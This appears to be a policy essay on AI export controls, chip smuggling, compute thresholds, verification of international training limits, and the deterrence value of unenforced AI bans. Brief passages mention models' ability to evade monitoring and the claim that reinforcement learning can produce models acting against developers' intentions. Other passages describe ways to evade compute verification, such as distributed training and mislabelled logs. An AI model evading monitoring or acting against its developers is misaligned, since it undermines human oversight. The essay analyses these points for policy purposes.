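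The government retreated from something close to a prohibition even though detection was not a problem. It knew where the models were, and the company obeyed within hours. Officials may have retreated because the commitments gave them what they wanted. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026), a commentary for the website Foreign Policy In Focus, offers another explanation, that the order was hard to sustain while comparable capabilities remained available elsewhere. The order fully controlled two products but not the hacking ability that had prompted it. The two explanations are compatible.

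It also changed how other companies behaved. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to selected partners at the government's request. Adam Conner's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, contrasts these events with an executive order of 2 June, which had disclaimed any mandatory licensing. Conner continued the argument in *The Many Open Questions*, published in the legal publication Lawfare in October 2026.

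American policy is therefore strictest on the models that are easiest to recall. The government can have a closed model switched off if it proves dangerous after release, but an open model can't be recalled. That is a reason to examine open models more carefully before release. An article in Tech Policy Press made a similar argument, calling a ban on open models "a terrible idea" but saying they should still be subject to duties to reduce risk. *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* proposes allowing any model, open or closed, onto the American market if it passes safety tests. Such tests could keep a model out of American products, but they couldn't stop people from running it on computers in America.

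### The argument for adapting

Some researchers think governments should spend less effort on stopping capabilities from spreading and more on preparing for the spread. Helen Toner of Georgetown University argues in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025) that a capability is expensive for the first developer to reach but quickly becomes cheaper for everyone else. To stop it from spreading, a government would have to monitor more and more people using less and less computing power. Toner proposes building defences in the time before a capability becomes widespread, which she calls an "adaptation buffer".

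Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. At that rate, work that costs $1,000 today would cost about $77 in a year and $6 in two. The estimate covers the cost of using models, not training them, so it is more useful for judging how soon ordinary criminals can afford a capability than how many developers a government would have to watch.

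*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi et al., 2024) describes how society could adapt by making harmful uses less likely, defending against those that occur, and repairing the damage afterwards. Against cyberattacks, this might mean prosecuting attackers, fixing vulnerable software and keeping backups. The paper presents adaptation as a complement to controls on AI, which become less feasible as more developers can build advanced systems.

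Narayanan and Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, are more hostile to controls. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that nonproliferation is infeasible to enforce and could make society more fragile by concentrating AI in a few companies. They would rather build defences at the points where attacks arrive. For example, an email provider can block a fraudulent message whether or not access to the model that wrote it was restricted.

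Recent cyberattacks support part of this argument. On 24 November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). Attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to other models. The agency said the attacks were faster and more persistent but not a new kind of attack, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen.

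But many organisations don't follow good practice. In late September and early October, attackers breached several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions, reportedly with a Chinese open-source hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. Banks have more money for security than most hospitals or town councils. Adaptation may be the more practical policy, but it could still leave many victims while it takes place. Keeping weights closed also doesn't keep a model away from criminals, because they can buy resold access.

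### What delay and data filtering can add

Toner's proposal itself gives a reason to value delay, because a longer buffer gives more time to prepare. In April 2026 Anthropic judged an early version of Mythos too dangerous for general release. Five months later, according to the House Homeland Security Committee, an American developer reported that the newest open model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete cyberattack tools at a comparable level. In five months, defenders can fix many flaws in widely used software, but they cannot replace all the old systems that no longer receive updates.

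Companies can try to lengthen such gaps by making their models harder to copy. Zhou reports that Anthropic introduced measures against distillation in October 2026, including software that detects attempts to extract a model's abilities in bulk. The company said it had cut by 90% to 99% the amount of its models' reasoning that outsiders could extract. These measures slow only developers who rely on distillation, and they could also disrupt legitimate customers, as Anthropic acknowledged.

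A country that restricts only its own developers may not delay open models by much. An article in Just Security argues that ending American work on open models would probably not slow China and would lead the rest of the world to build on Chinese ones. This is a strong objection to a unilateral ban on all open models, but a weaker one to withholding a single model that is well ahead of every open rival, because users have no equivalent to switch to.

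Some harms also leave little room for adaptation. A bank can restore its data from backups after a cyberattack and learn from it, but an engineered virus could spread around the world before anyone had a vaccine, so a single successful attacker might be enough to cause a pandemic. How strongly this supports restricting models depends on how much they would help an attacker, who would also need materials, equipment and laboratory skill. If they would help substantially, delaying access by even a year or two could be very valuable.

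Developers may be able to publish a model without its most dangerous knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by training several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, after removing texts related to biological threats from some of the training data. An automated filter selected the texts, using less than 1% as much computing as the training. The filtered models knew much less about biological threats and did no worse on unrelated tests.

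The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing knowledge. The models substantially resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of relevant text, more than ten times as much as models with safeguards added after ordinary training could withstand. Removing a model's refusals exposes knowledge still in its weights, but a filtered model never learned that knowledge, so an attacker also has to supply it.

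The filtered models could still use dangerous information if someone put it in the prompt or let them search for it. They were far smaller than Kimi K3, and a larger model might infer more of what the filter removed. Filtering probably suits biology better than hacking, because a developer can leave out texts about dangerous pathogens without making the model much worse at other things, while the skills needed to find flaws in software overlap heavily with those needed to write it.

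A government could require developers to filter forbidden knowledge out of a model, and test the model for that knowledge before its weights are published. The requirement would bind only developers within the government's jurisdiction. If one developer elsewhere published an equally capable unfiltered model, people looking for the missing knowledge could download that one.

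## Can computing power be monitored well enough to support limits on AI?

A government that cannot recall a published model can still try to control the chips needed to train the next one. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Chips are much easier to track than essays or model weights, but smugglers have moved a large number of them into China, and better training methods keep reducing how many chips a given model requires.

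### Why chips look controllable

Chips can't be copied the way software can, and very few companies can make the best ones. The American company Nvidia designs most of them, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures nearly all of those, and the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the most advanced machines for printing their circuits. China has no full substitute. According to the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, Nvidia's leading chips are five to eight times as powerful as the best from China's Huawei. The institute cites an estimate that in 2026 Huawei will produce only about 1% to 2% as much advanced AI computing capacity as the United States.

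Outsiders can also estimate how many chips exist, as Epoch AI does from sales figures and customs records. Because chips differ in speed, researchers usually count them in "H100-equivalents". ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains that this number is a chip's peak speed divided by that of the H100, an Nvidia chip from 2022.

The table gives rough estimates of what a training run needs. The estimates are based on H100s running for 100 days at 40% of peak speed, with 1.4 kilowatts of power per chip including cooling, and a rental price of $2 per chip per hour.

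| Operations used in training | H100 chips | Power | Rental cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ | 29,000 | 40 megawatts | $140 million |
| 10²⁵ | 2,900 | 4 megawatts | $14 million |
| 10²⁴ | 290 | 0.4 megawatts | $1.4 million |

A 40-megawatt site needs a large power connection and rows of cooling equipment that satellites can photograph, while a 4-megawatt site looks like any of thousands of ordinary data centres. How well a government can enforce a limit on training therefore depends heavily on where it sets the limit.

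### What each kind of check can show

Before a sale, a chip seller applying for an export licence tells BIS, the Commerce Department's export control bureau, which chips it wants to ship, who will receive them and for what purpose. BIS guidance of May 2026 made clear that a Chinese company cannot avoid the licence requirement by buying through a foreign subsidiary, according to *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D:5 and Macau-headquartered entities* (2026). But an application identifies only the declared buyer, so it doesn't show who is really paying or whether the buyer will resell the chips.

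Cloud companies could report on customers who rent chips instead of buying them. In January 2024, the Biden administration proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers and report large training runs, but it left office without finalising the rule. ChinaTalk argues that the government needs a scheme like this to know how China uses American computing power. A cloud company knows who pays and how many hours of chip time they use, but it usually can't read their code or data, so it may be unable to tell whether they are training a model or running one. Customers can also rent through a front company or divide the work among several providers.

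Location checks would deal with chips that disappear after a legal sale. In one design, a trusted server sends a message to the chip, which signs a reply with a secret key stored inside it. Since no signal travels faster than light, the time the reply takes sets a limit on the distance:

maximum distance = (speed of light × round-trip time) / 2

If a server in Singapore gets a reply within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. It cannot be in mainland China or on the island of Hainan, which is nearly 2,000 kilometres away. A slow network can make a chip seem farther away than it is, so a late reply doesn't prove smuggling. A chip can seem closer than it is only if someone extracts its key and puts it in another device.

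The location check does not show who is using the chip, and an engineer in Beijing can rent one that has never left Singapore. The check also works only on chips with the feature switched on. Nvidia developed location software in 2025 but made it optional, and a buyer who plans to smuggle chips has no reason to install it. In May 2025, members of both houses of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act, which would make location verification compulsory for exported AI chips. In early December 2026, Congress was also considering stricter chip controls in its annual defence bill, according to *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls* (The Washington Sun, 2026).

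### How many chips get through

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents of computing power had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate is 660,000, about a third of all the AI computing power in China. The low estimate would be just under a fifth of the total, and the high estimate more than half.

The range is so wide because researchers have to infer most smuggling from indirect evidence. Indictments and investigative reporting alone point to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI. That figure includes many allegations that have not been proven in court, but it omits smugglers who were never caught. The think tank CNAS (2025) had earlier searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. The sellers' claimed stock implied a total of about 100,000 H100s, though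 CNAS called these data patchy and probably unreliable.

Trade statistics provide a separate check on chip smuggling, because two countries should record the same shipment. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of such exports to China. Smuggling would explain the gap. Differences in how the two countries classify goods or record shipments that only pass through Malaysia might also explain it, although a gap this large is hard to attribute entirely to bookkeeping.

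Nvidia has called smuggling "a drop in the bucket", according to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*. That is compatible with Epoch AI's estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents if the comparison is with the global stock, of which they were only about 3%. But the controls are meant to limit China's computing power, and the same number of chips is very large compared with that.

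The routes by which restricted chips reach China are fairly well known. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) uses Chinese government records and Southeast Asian trade data to trace chips through university purchases and shipments through third countries. *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (Dennis, 2026) describes four federal cases since 2025 in which shell companies and false paperwork were used to move hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of chips.

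Even after an inspection, it can be hard to establish what happened to a company's chips. Megaspeed, a nominally Singaporean company, reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) reports that Nvidia found about 86,000 of them when it audited the company at the US government's request. Nvidia later said that it had visited more warehouses and identified "substantially" all the chips. Megaspeed denies smuggling. If the roughly 50,000 chips that the audit did not find were as fast as H100s, they could complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in about two months.

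Other warning signs were visible before the chips left. In March 2026, prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with smuggling AI servers to China. A firm in Bangkok had reportedly received about $2.5 billion worth of the company's servers. Grunewald calculates that these would have needed more than 100 megawatts of data centre capacity, when Thailand had only a few hundred. Comparing the two figures would have given anyone reason to ask where the servers were going, so this was mainly a failure to check. Dennis reports that the agency responsible for the controls has only a fraction of the money involved in the trade it polices.

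### The gap for rented chips

Until November 2026, a Chinese company could generally rent chips abroad that it was not allowed to buy. Megaspeed rented servers in Southeast Asia to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. This was legal as long as neither the chips' owner nor the owner's ultimate parent company was headquartered in China. Grunewald estimates that smuggled and rented chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI computing power.

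A rule that took effect on 19 November is meant to close this gap by preventing companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions (BIS, 2026). It requires a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips if the supplier knows that the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China or certain other countries. The rule doesn't forbid renting as such.

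Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) sets out the main details:

- "Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with.
- Data centres count as one if they are linked to share work, so an operator cannot stay under the threshold by dividing a cluster between two buildings.
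- Data centres that already provided this much computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days to obtain a licence, which gives them until 17 February 2027.
- Most sales of these chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand now need a licence too, unless the buyer has its headquarters in the United States.

An H100 scores about 15,800 on this measure, so the threshold equals roughly 760 of them. Running continuously for a year at 40% of peak speed, that many chips could perform about 10²⁵ operations. The rule therefore targets large training projects, but a company willing to train for a year could still produce a fairly capable model using just under the threshold number of chips.

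Enforcement depends on what the supplier knows. American export law counts deliberate ignorance as knowledge, so a company cannot protect itself by refusing to ask questions. But it may ask and receive a false answer. The rule also covers data centres that change customers after the chips arrive, but officials would need records from data centres in other countries to discover these changes. According to Morrison Foerster, the government also made contestable claims about whether some earlier arrangements were legal.

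The US House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 for the Remote Access Security Act, according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift*. The bill would let the government regulate remote access directly, without having to attach conditions to hardware sales.

### Why the United States reopened some sales

By the time the US government was tightening the rules on renting chips, it had already loosened the rules on buying some. In April 2025, it required a licence for the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for China. In July, it said it would grant the licences. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said the United States wanted Chinese developers to depend on American technology, and he linked the decision to a trade deal over rare-earth magnets.

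In December 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could also sell China the much more powerful H200, with the US government taking 25% of the proceeds. He said the policy would support American jobs and benefit taxpayers. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the change into effect in January. Officials, whose default had been to refuse licences for such chips, would now judge each application individually.

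The new policy limits sales to China to half the volume sold to American customers. An independent laboratory in the United States must test every shipment, and the buyer must screen its customers to prevent unauthorised remote access. The application must list remote users from China and several other countries, according to the rule's text in the Federal Register.

In their explanations, Lutnick and Trump cited trade, revenue and technological influence. Neither said that smuggling had made the ban pointless. Some supporters of looser controls argued that enforcement was easy. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said in June 2025 that AI servers were eight feet tall and weighed two tons, so an inspector could simply visit a data centre and count them. Grunewald notes that Jensen Huang of Nvidia spent years insisting that there was no evidence of any smuggling. Universities cited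 failed detection as a reason to relax their AI bans, but in the chip debate, evidence of failed enforcement has mostly strengthened the case for tighter controls. Companies that want to sell more chips therefore have reason to play down that evidence.

The H200 decision loosened chip policy only narrowly, since newer chips such as the B300 are still banned. The rule on rented chips tightened policy by restricting something that had been legal. Both changes came within a single year, and failed enforcement explains only the tightening.

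Legal sales could in principle reduce smuggling by giving Chinese companies another source of chips, and unlike smuggling, they leave records. But Grunewald estimates only about 40,000 H200s had entered mainland China under the new licences by November 2026, less than a third as many chips as Megaspeed alone had imported. Smugglers also offer newer chips than the licences allow, so they will probably still find customers.

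### How compute thresholds work and why they erode

Some laws decide which models they cover by setting a compute threshold, an amount of computation used in training above which legal duties apply.

| Rule | Threshold | Effect | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ operations | The law presumes that the model poses systemic risk, so its developer must assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents | In force |
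| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations | Developers must report serious incidents, and large ones must publish a safety framework | In force |
| President Biden's 2023 executive order | 10²⁶ operations | Developers had to report to the federal government | Revoked in January 2025 |
| Biden administration's "diffusion" rule | 10²⁶ operations | Exporting the weights of a closed model would have required a licence | Never enforced, mostly rescinded in November 2026 |

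Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* gives the threshold for the control on model weights. The November rule on remote access formally removed that control from American export law.

A threshold is convenient because a developer can calculate the number before training begins. It doesn't require anyone to agree on what makes a model dangerous. But it measures what goes into a model, and the relationship between computation and capability changes quickly. Ho and colleagues, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. If so, a capability that needed C₀ operations at first needs

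C(t) = C₀ / 6ᵗ

after t years. The requirement falls tenfold in log 10 / log 6 ≈ 1.29 years. A model that took 10²⁶ operations can then be matched with 10²⁵ after about 15 months, and with 10²⁴ after about 31. Even if efficiency improved only threefold a year, a tenfold reduction would take just over two years. Laws usually last much longer than that.

Data from Anthropic suggest that California's threshold of 10²⁶ training operations already misses important models. In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models it released that year fell below 10²⁶, including some that set performance records, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Some used much less. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that outsiders had generally overestimated the figures, and that relying on the threshold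 alone had left an incident involving Hugging Face outside regulation, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). California's law can still cover a developer if any of its models exceeds the threshold, so its smaller models may still be subject to some duties.

Since June, Anthropic has proposed lowering the threshold for large developers to 10²⁵ operations. Sacks objected that this was about one-hundredth of the computation used for leading models and would burden smaller companies, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). The concern is reasonable, because renting the chips for a 10²⁵ run costs about $14 million, which many start-ups can afford. Lawmakers can address it by also setting a minimum revenue, as California did for its strictest duties. If some leading models use less than 10²⁶ operations,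 the gap between them and the proposed threshold is much smaller than a hundredfold. McCandlish expected the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most other developers, because the company believes it trains more efficiently.

Lawmakers can also update the computing threshold. The AI Act lets the European Commission change its threshold as algorithms improve, and designate a model as posing systemic risk even if it falls below it. Lowering the threshold keeps capable models covered but brings in more developers, including many whose models are well behind the best. Eventually it would make compliance harder to check, because smaller training runs are easier to hide.

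### What Kaplan would measure instead

Kaplan was responding to Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who suggested in November 2026 that AI companies agree on common limits based partly on *pretraining loss*, and not cross a limit until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The loss measures how badly it predicts.

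In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) welcomed the idea but described three drawbacks. The first is that loss doesn't capture the effects of reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which models practise tasks and receive rewards for doing them well. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 model but scored 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first. These comparisons are approximate, because the companies measure loss on different texts and Anthropic tested the models under varying conditions.

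Loss is also easy to manipulate. A company could change its training methods to make its loss look worse without making the model less capable, an argument summarised in 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). A limit on pretraining alone would also encourage companies to do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that act against their developers' intentions. Anthropic uses thousands of environments for this kind of training and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

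Kaplan also wants companies to track the overall capability of finished models, those models' ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Independent evaluators would have access to the companies' internal processes.

Capability tests are closer than computing power to the dangers people fear, but they are harder to enforce against a company or country that doesn't cooperate. Customs records and satellite images can help outsiders estimate how many chips a company has, but measuring how well a model evades monitoring requires access to the model. A developer that wanted to pass could also withhold its best version. Capability tests come after training, when a dangerous model may already exist and thieves could copy it. Computing power is therefore more useful for deciding whom to inspect than for deciding whether a model is safe.

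### Verifying an international limit

Suppose that several countries agreed not to train models above a certain size. Each would want evidence that the others were complying, without revealing its own commercial or military secrets. Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to do this in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). It has three layers:

1. Governments track chips from the factory onwards, so that nobody can secretly collect enough for a large training run.
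2. Software built into each chip occasionally records a fingerprint of the weights in its memory.
3. Developers keep records of each training run and use them to prove to inspectors that the run obeyed the rules and produced the weights with those fingerprints.

The fingerprint is a short code calculated from the weights. It doesn't reveal them, but inspectors could tell if a developer later presented different weights, because the codes would not match. Inspectors could check the records by repeating small parts of the training on computers that stay inside the developer's building.

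Inspectors would not have to examine every chip. If a forbidden run occupies a share f of the chips and inspectors check n of them at random, the chance of finding at least one is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If a banned run uses 1% of the chips, 300 random checks have about a 95% chance of finding it. This works only for chips that inspectors know about, so tracking chips is the most important layer of monitoring.

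Baker, Kulp and colleagues describe six largely independent ways to verify compliance in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025). One uses security features built into the chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to them, and three rely on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. If one approach failed, the others might still expose a violation. The researchers think states could eventually verify compliance this way, but caution that many of the technologies still have to be built or tested against determined opponents. Whistleblower programmes need no new hardware, though they would be least reliable in countries where exposing a state secret can lead to prison.

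A more recent proposal, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), would check how companies divide their computing power instead of limiting individual training runs. Each company would log every job's user, chip type, model and chip-hours, then publish the share of its computing power that went to making AI more capable. In the paper's example, that share falls from 66% to 20% under an agreement to slow down, and serving customers takes up 51%.

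They conclude that their basic method would not be robust enough to verify a slowdown, because companies would have strong incentives to mislabel their work. With additional auditing, they think the error could be limited to about 6% even if companies tried hard to cheat. If that means 6% of a company's total computing power, a reported 20% might really be 26%, which is still far below 66%. But for a company with a million H100-equivalents, 6% is 60,000 chips, enough for a 10²⁶ training run in about 50 days. The audit might therefore be able to verify a general slowdown but not a ban on large training runs.

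### Distributed training, hidden sites and secrecy

Developers don't have to put all their chips in one place. Training normally requires chips to exchange data constantly, but *DiLoCo* (Douillard et al., 2023) showed that eight groups of chips could each train separately, synchronise only occasionally, and get equally good results with 500 times less communication. The models were tiny by current standards, but a developer who could do the same with large ones might replace one conspicuous site with ten that look ordinary.

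Distributed training hides the data centres but not the purchase of their chips. Ten sites with 2,900 chips each still need 29,000 chips, and an agreement that tracks chips from the factory would count them wherever they went. For the same reason, the American rule on remote access counts linked data centres together. Monitoring is hardest if the chips were never tracked.

China may already have hundreds of thousands of smuggled AI chips. By Epoch AI's median estimate, less than 5% of the computing power smuggled by the end of 2025 would be enough to complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in 100 days. The chips probably belong to many different owners, and a government would have to bring enough of them together without employees, suppliers or foreign intelligence services noticing. That would be difficult for a company, but much less so for a powerful state.

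Kaplan's figures made some supporters of international agreements more pessimistic. On the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026, *backslashN's Shortform*) argued that the figures were bad news for most proposals that rely on monitoring computing power, because unmonitored chips may soon be enough to train a dangerous model, if they aren't already. Vladimir Nesov replied that this depends on how much computation the dangerous capabilities require. The figures apply only to "most" Claude models, so Anthropic's strongest ones may have used more than 10²⁶ operations. Nesov guessed that matching one of them would still take about 10²⁶, even with the latest methods. Another commenter thought the main consequence was that a pause could not last as long as its supporters had hoped.

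Secrecy makes all these estimates less certain. AI companies usually don't disclose how much computation they use, and McCandlish acknowledged that Anthropic's disclosure put it at a competitive disadvantage. States would be even more reluctant to let foreign inspectors into military data centres. Fingerprints and checks inside the developer's building could protect the weights, but inspectors might still learn how many chips a country has and how it uses them.

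If governments tracked all new AI chips from now on, the untracked ones would quickly become a small share of total computing power, because the computing power of newly sold chips has been growing about 2.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI. But if algorithms keep improving sixfold a year, each untracked chip will be able to do more. At that rate, a cluster of 290 H100s, which can perform about 10²⁴ operations in 100 days, could 31 months from now train a model that needs 10²⁶ operations today. A limit meant to keep that capability out of reach would have to fall from 10²⁶ to 10²⁴ operations over the same period, and inspectors would then be looking for clusters of a few hundred chips.

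## Is a ban worth keeping if it catches few violators?

A ban can deter many more people than its enforcers catch. Suppose 600 of 1,000 students would have a chatbot write their essay if the rules allowed it, and a ban reduces the number to 400. If the university catches eight of the 400, it has found only 2% of the violators, but 200 students have written their own essays because of the ban. A low detection rate is therefore not enough reason to repeal the ban. The university also needs to know how many people obey when no one is watching and what they lose by obeying.

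### Becker's model of deterrence

Becker (1968), in *Crime and Punishment*, treated lawbreaking as an economic choice, in which people break a rule if they expect to gain more than they lose. In its simplest form, with p as the chance of punishment, F as the penalty and G as the gain from breaking the rule, a ban deters someone if

p × F > G

If AI saves a student ten hours and the chance of punishment is 2%, the penalty has to be worse than losing 500 hours to deter its use. That is 50 times the gain, or roughly a semester of full-time study. If the chance is only 0.5%, the threshold rises to 2,000 hours, which is more than a year's work. This version of the model assumes people are risk-neutral. A smaller penalty would deter someone who dreads even a small chance of expulsion.

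Harsher penalties may not make up for a low chance of punishment, even though a university can double a penalty without hiring anyone. *Economics of Criminal Behaviour*, a survey of the research, reports that most studies find a deterrent effect from the probability of punishment and, to a lesser degree, from its severity. A 2% chance of a penalty 50 times harsher may therefore deter fewer people than the certainty of the original penalty.

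False accusations cause a bigger problem. If innocent people face a chance q of punishment, obeying the rule only reduces the risk from p to q, so the condition becomes

(p − q) × F > G

Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 students break a ban, and the university punishes 2% of them along with 0.1% of the students who obeyed. It punishes 20 violators and nine innocent students. To deter violations, the penalty now has to be about 53 times the gain, only slightly more than before, but nearly a third of the students who lose a semester did nothing wrong. If the university punished innocent students at the same rate as guilty ones, no penalty would deter anyone, because obeying would offer no protection.

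Harsh penalties can also reduce the chance of punishment. A hearing board that can expel a student will want stronger evidence than one that can only deduct marks, and the people enforcing these bans lack evidence.

Becker thought a good enforcement policy could leave some violations. According to the Encyclopedia of Law and Economics, he looked for the policy that minimized the sum of the harm from crime and the cost of fighting it. By that standard, a ban with many undetected violators can still be worthwhile if it prevents enough harm at a low enough cost.

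### The case for repeal

The best argument for repealing a ban that catches few violators is that it mainly hurts honest people, who give up a useful tool while others keep using it. If students compete for a limited number of scholarships, for example, an honest student can lose one to somebody who cheated. Better AI makes this worse by giving violators a larger advantage.

Enforcement also becomes selective. Examiners with little evidence have to act on whatever turns up, such as a careless mistake, a tip from a rival or a writing style that seems suspicious. Students who can pay for better software or a human editor are more likely to avoid detection. The few people punished may be the least skilful violators, or the ones their teachers already distrusted.

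Some people who see others break a rule every day without consequences may also take other rules less seriously. *Expressive Enforcement*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, argues that some of a law's message comes from its enactment, but much of it comes from how officials enforce it. A university that announces a ban and then ignores violations may lead students to think it doesn't care.

Finally, a ban leads students to hide their AI use. A student who fears punishment won't ask a teacher how to check a chatbot's claims, and the teacher won't find out which assignments students no longer do themselves. If the university allowed AI, it could at least teach students to use it well.

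These are serious drawbacks, but repealing a ban doesn't always help the people who obeyed it. Allowing every athlete to take steroids would remove the cheats' advantage, but it would also give honest athletes a reason to take them. Letting all students use a chatbot for an essay that is meant to help them learn makes the marks fairer but can leave everyone learning less. The fairness argument for repeal is strongest when the banned use is harmless or beneficial, as when a researcher wants help with English.

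### Impossible to obey or impossible to check

Critics sometimes call an unenforceable ban a defective law. In *The Morality of Law*, the legal philosopher Lon Fuller described eight ways to fail at making law, one of which is to demand the impossible. Waldron lists the corresponding principles and calls the one against demanding the impossible "practicability". Another, "congruence", requires officials to act according to the rules they have announced.

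A ban on AI-written essays usually meets the first requirement, because a student can obey it by not using a chatbot, even if nobody can check. Courts similarly tell jurors not to read about a case at home, and few people would call that instruction impossible to obey, although a judge has little chance of catching a juror who ignores it.

A badly written ban can be nearly impossible to obey. A rule against AI "at any stage" is hard to follow because search engines and word processors include AI features that people may not notice. Even when a ban is reasonable, the method of enforcement can lead to punishment for people who obey it. If a university punishes everyone whose essay a detector flags, it will punish students whose natural style triggers the detector, even if they never used AI.

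The greater difficulty for a ban that nobody can check is congruence, the match between the announced rule and the enforced one. Officials who cannot tell who broke the rule will let most violators go and may punish people who complied. They can avoid punishing innocent people by acting only on strong evidence, but the enforced rule will then differ from the announced one. This is a reason for the university to be honest about how rarely it can prove a violation, but it doesn't settle whether the university should also permit the conduct.

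### The case for keeping the ban

People obey many rules even when they would not expect to be caught breaking them. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in the 1990s that lawmakers can change social norms by using law to state what is acceptable. Richard McAdams, another legal scholar, later explained how such statements can affect behaviour even without penalties.

A ban that catches few violators can still influence people by informing them. A new peer reviewer may not know that many colleagues consider it wrong to give a confidential manuscript to a chatbot, and a ban tells them so. A ban can also help people coordinate. Some students would rather write their own essays if most of their classmates do the same, and a clear ban gives them a reason to expect that. This expectation can last a long time without much enforcement, but it can collapse quickly once students learn that many others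 are cheating.

Scholars dispute how far this goes. Rasmusen, who reviewed McAdams's book alongside a more sceptical one by Frederick Schauer, concludes that coercion seems to dominate in law, either directly or by supporting the norms that people have internalised. He also notes that nobody believes all compliance comes from fear of penalties. If coercion does support those norms, a ban that is never enforced may gradually lose the moral support it started with.

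Evidence can also appear years after a violation. Essays and peer reviews stay on file, so better detectors can examine them later, and a former co-author may report the violation. Suppose a university catches 2% of violators immediately and 10% of the rest later. The total chance of punishment is then about 12%, and the penalty needed for deterrence falls from 50 times the gain from the violation to about 8.5 times. The real effect would be smaller, because people tend to worry less about distant penalties. But a university that repeals its ban loses this effect for work done after the repeal, since it cannot fairly punish students for something it allowed at the time.

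### What happens when people are asked not to use AI

Experiments with crowd workers, who do small paid tasks online, directly test how many people comply. In June 2023, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West estimated in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* that 33% to 46% of workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk used a language model when summarising medical abstracts. The temptation was strong because a chatbot could easily do this tedious task.

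*Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023) then tested ways to prevent this. The researchers randomly divided 720 workers on another platform, Prolific, into nine groups. Some workers received a direct request not to use AI, others only a hint to use their own words, and others neither. The researchers also made AI harder to use for some groups by showing the abstract as an image or by disabling copy and paste. They estimated AI use with a classifier trained for this task, and afterwards asked the workers whether they had used ChatGPT.

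| Obstacle to using AI | Estimated use, no request | Estimated use, direct request | Admitted use, no request | Admitted use, direct request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.6% | 24.0% | 15.8% | 3.0% |
| Abstract shown as an image | 21.5% | 15.9% | 10.4% | 6.6% |
| Copy and paste disabled | 24.1% | 15.8% | 4.9% | 9.1% |

Averaged over the three rows, the direct request reduced estimated AI use from 24.4% to 18.6%, a fall of about a quarter. So some people comply simply because someone asks, but most who would have used AI still used it. The hint to use their own words had no clear effect. Combining a direct request with an obstacle reduced use by over 40% compared with doing neither.

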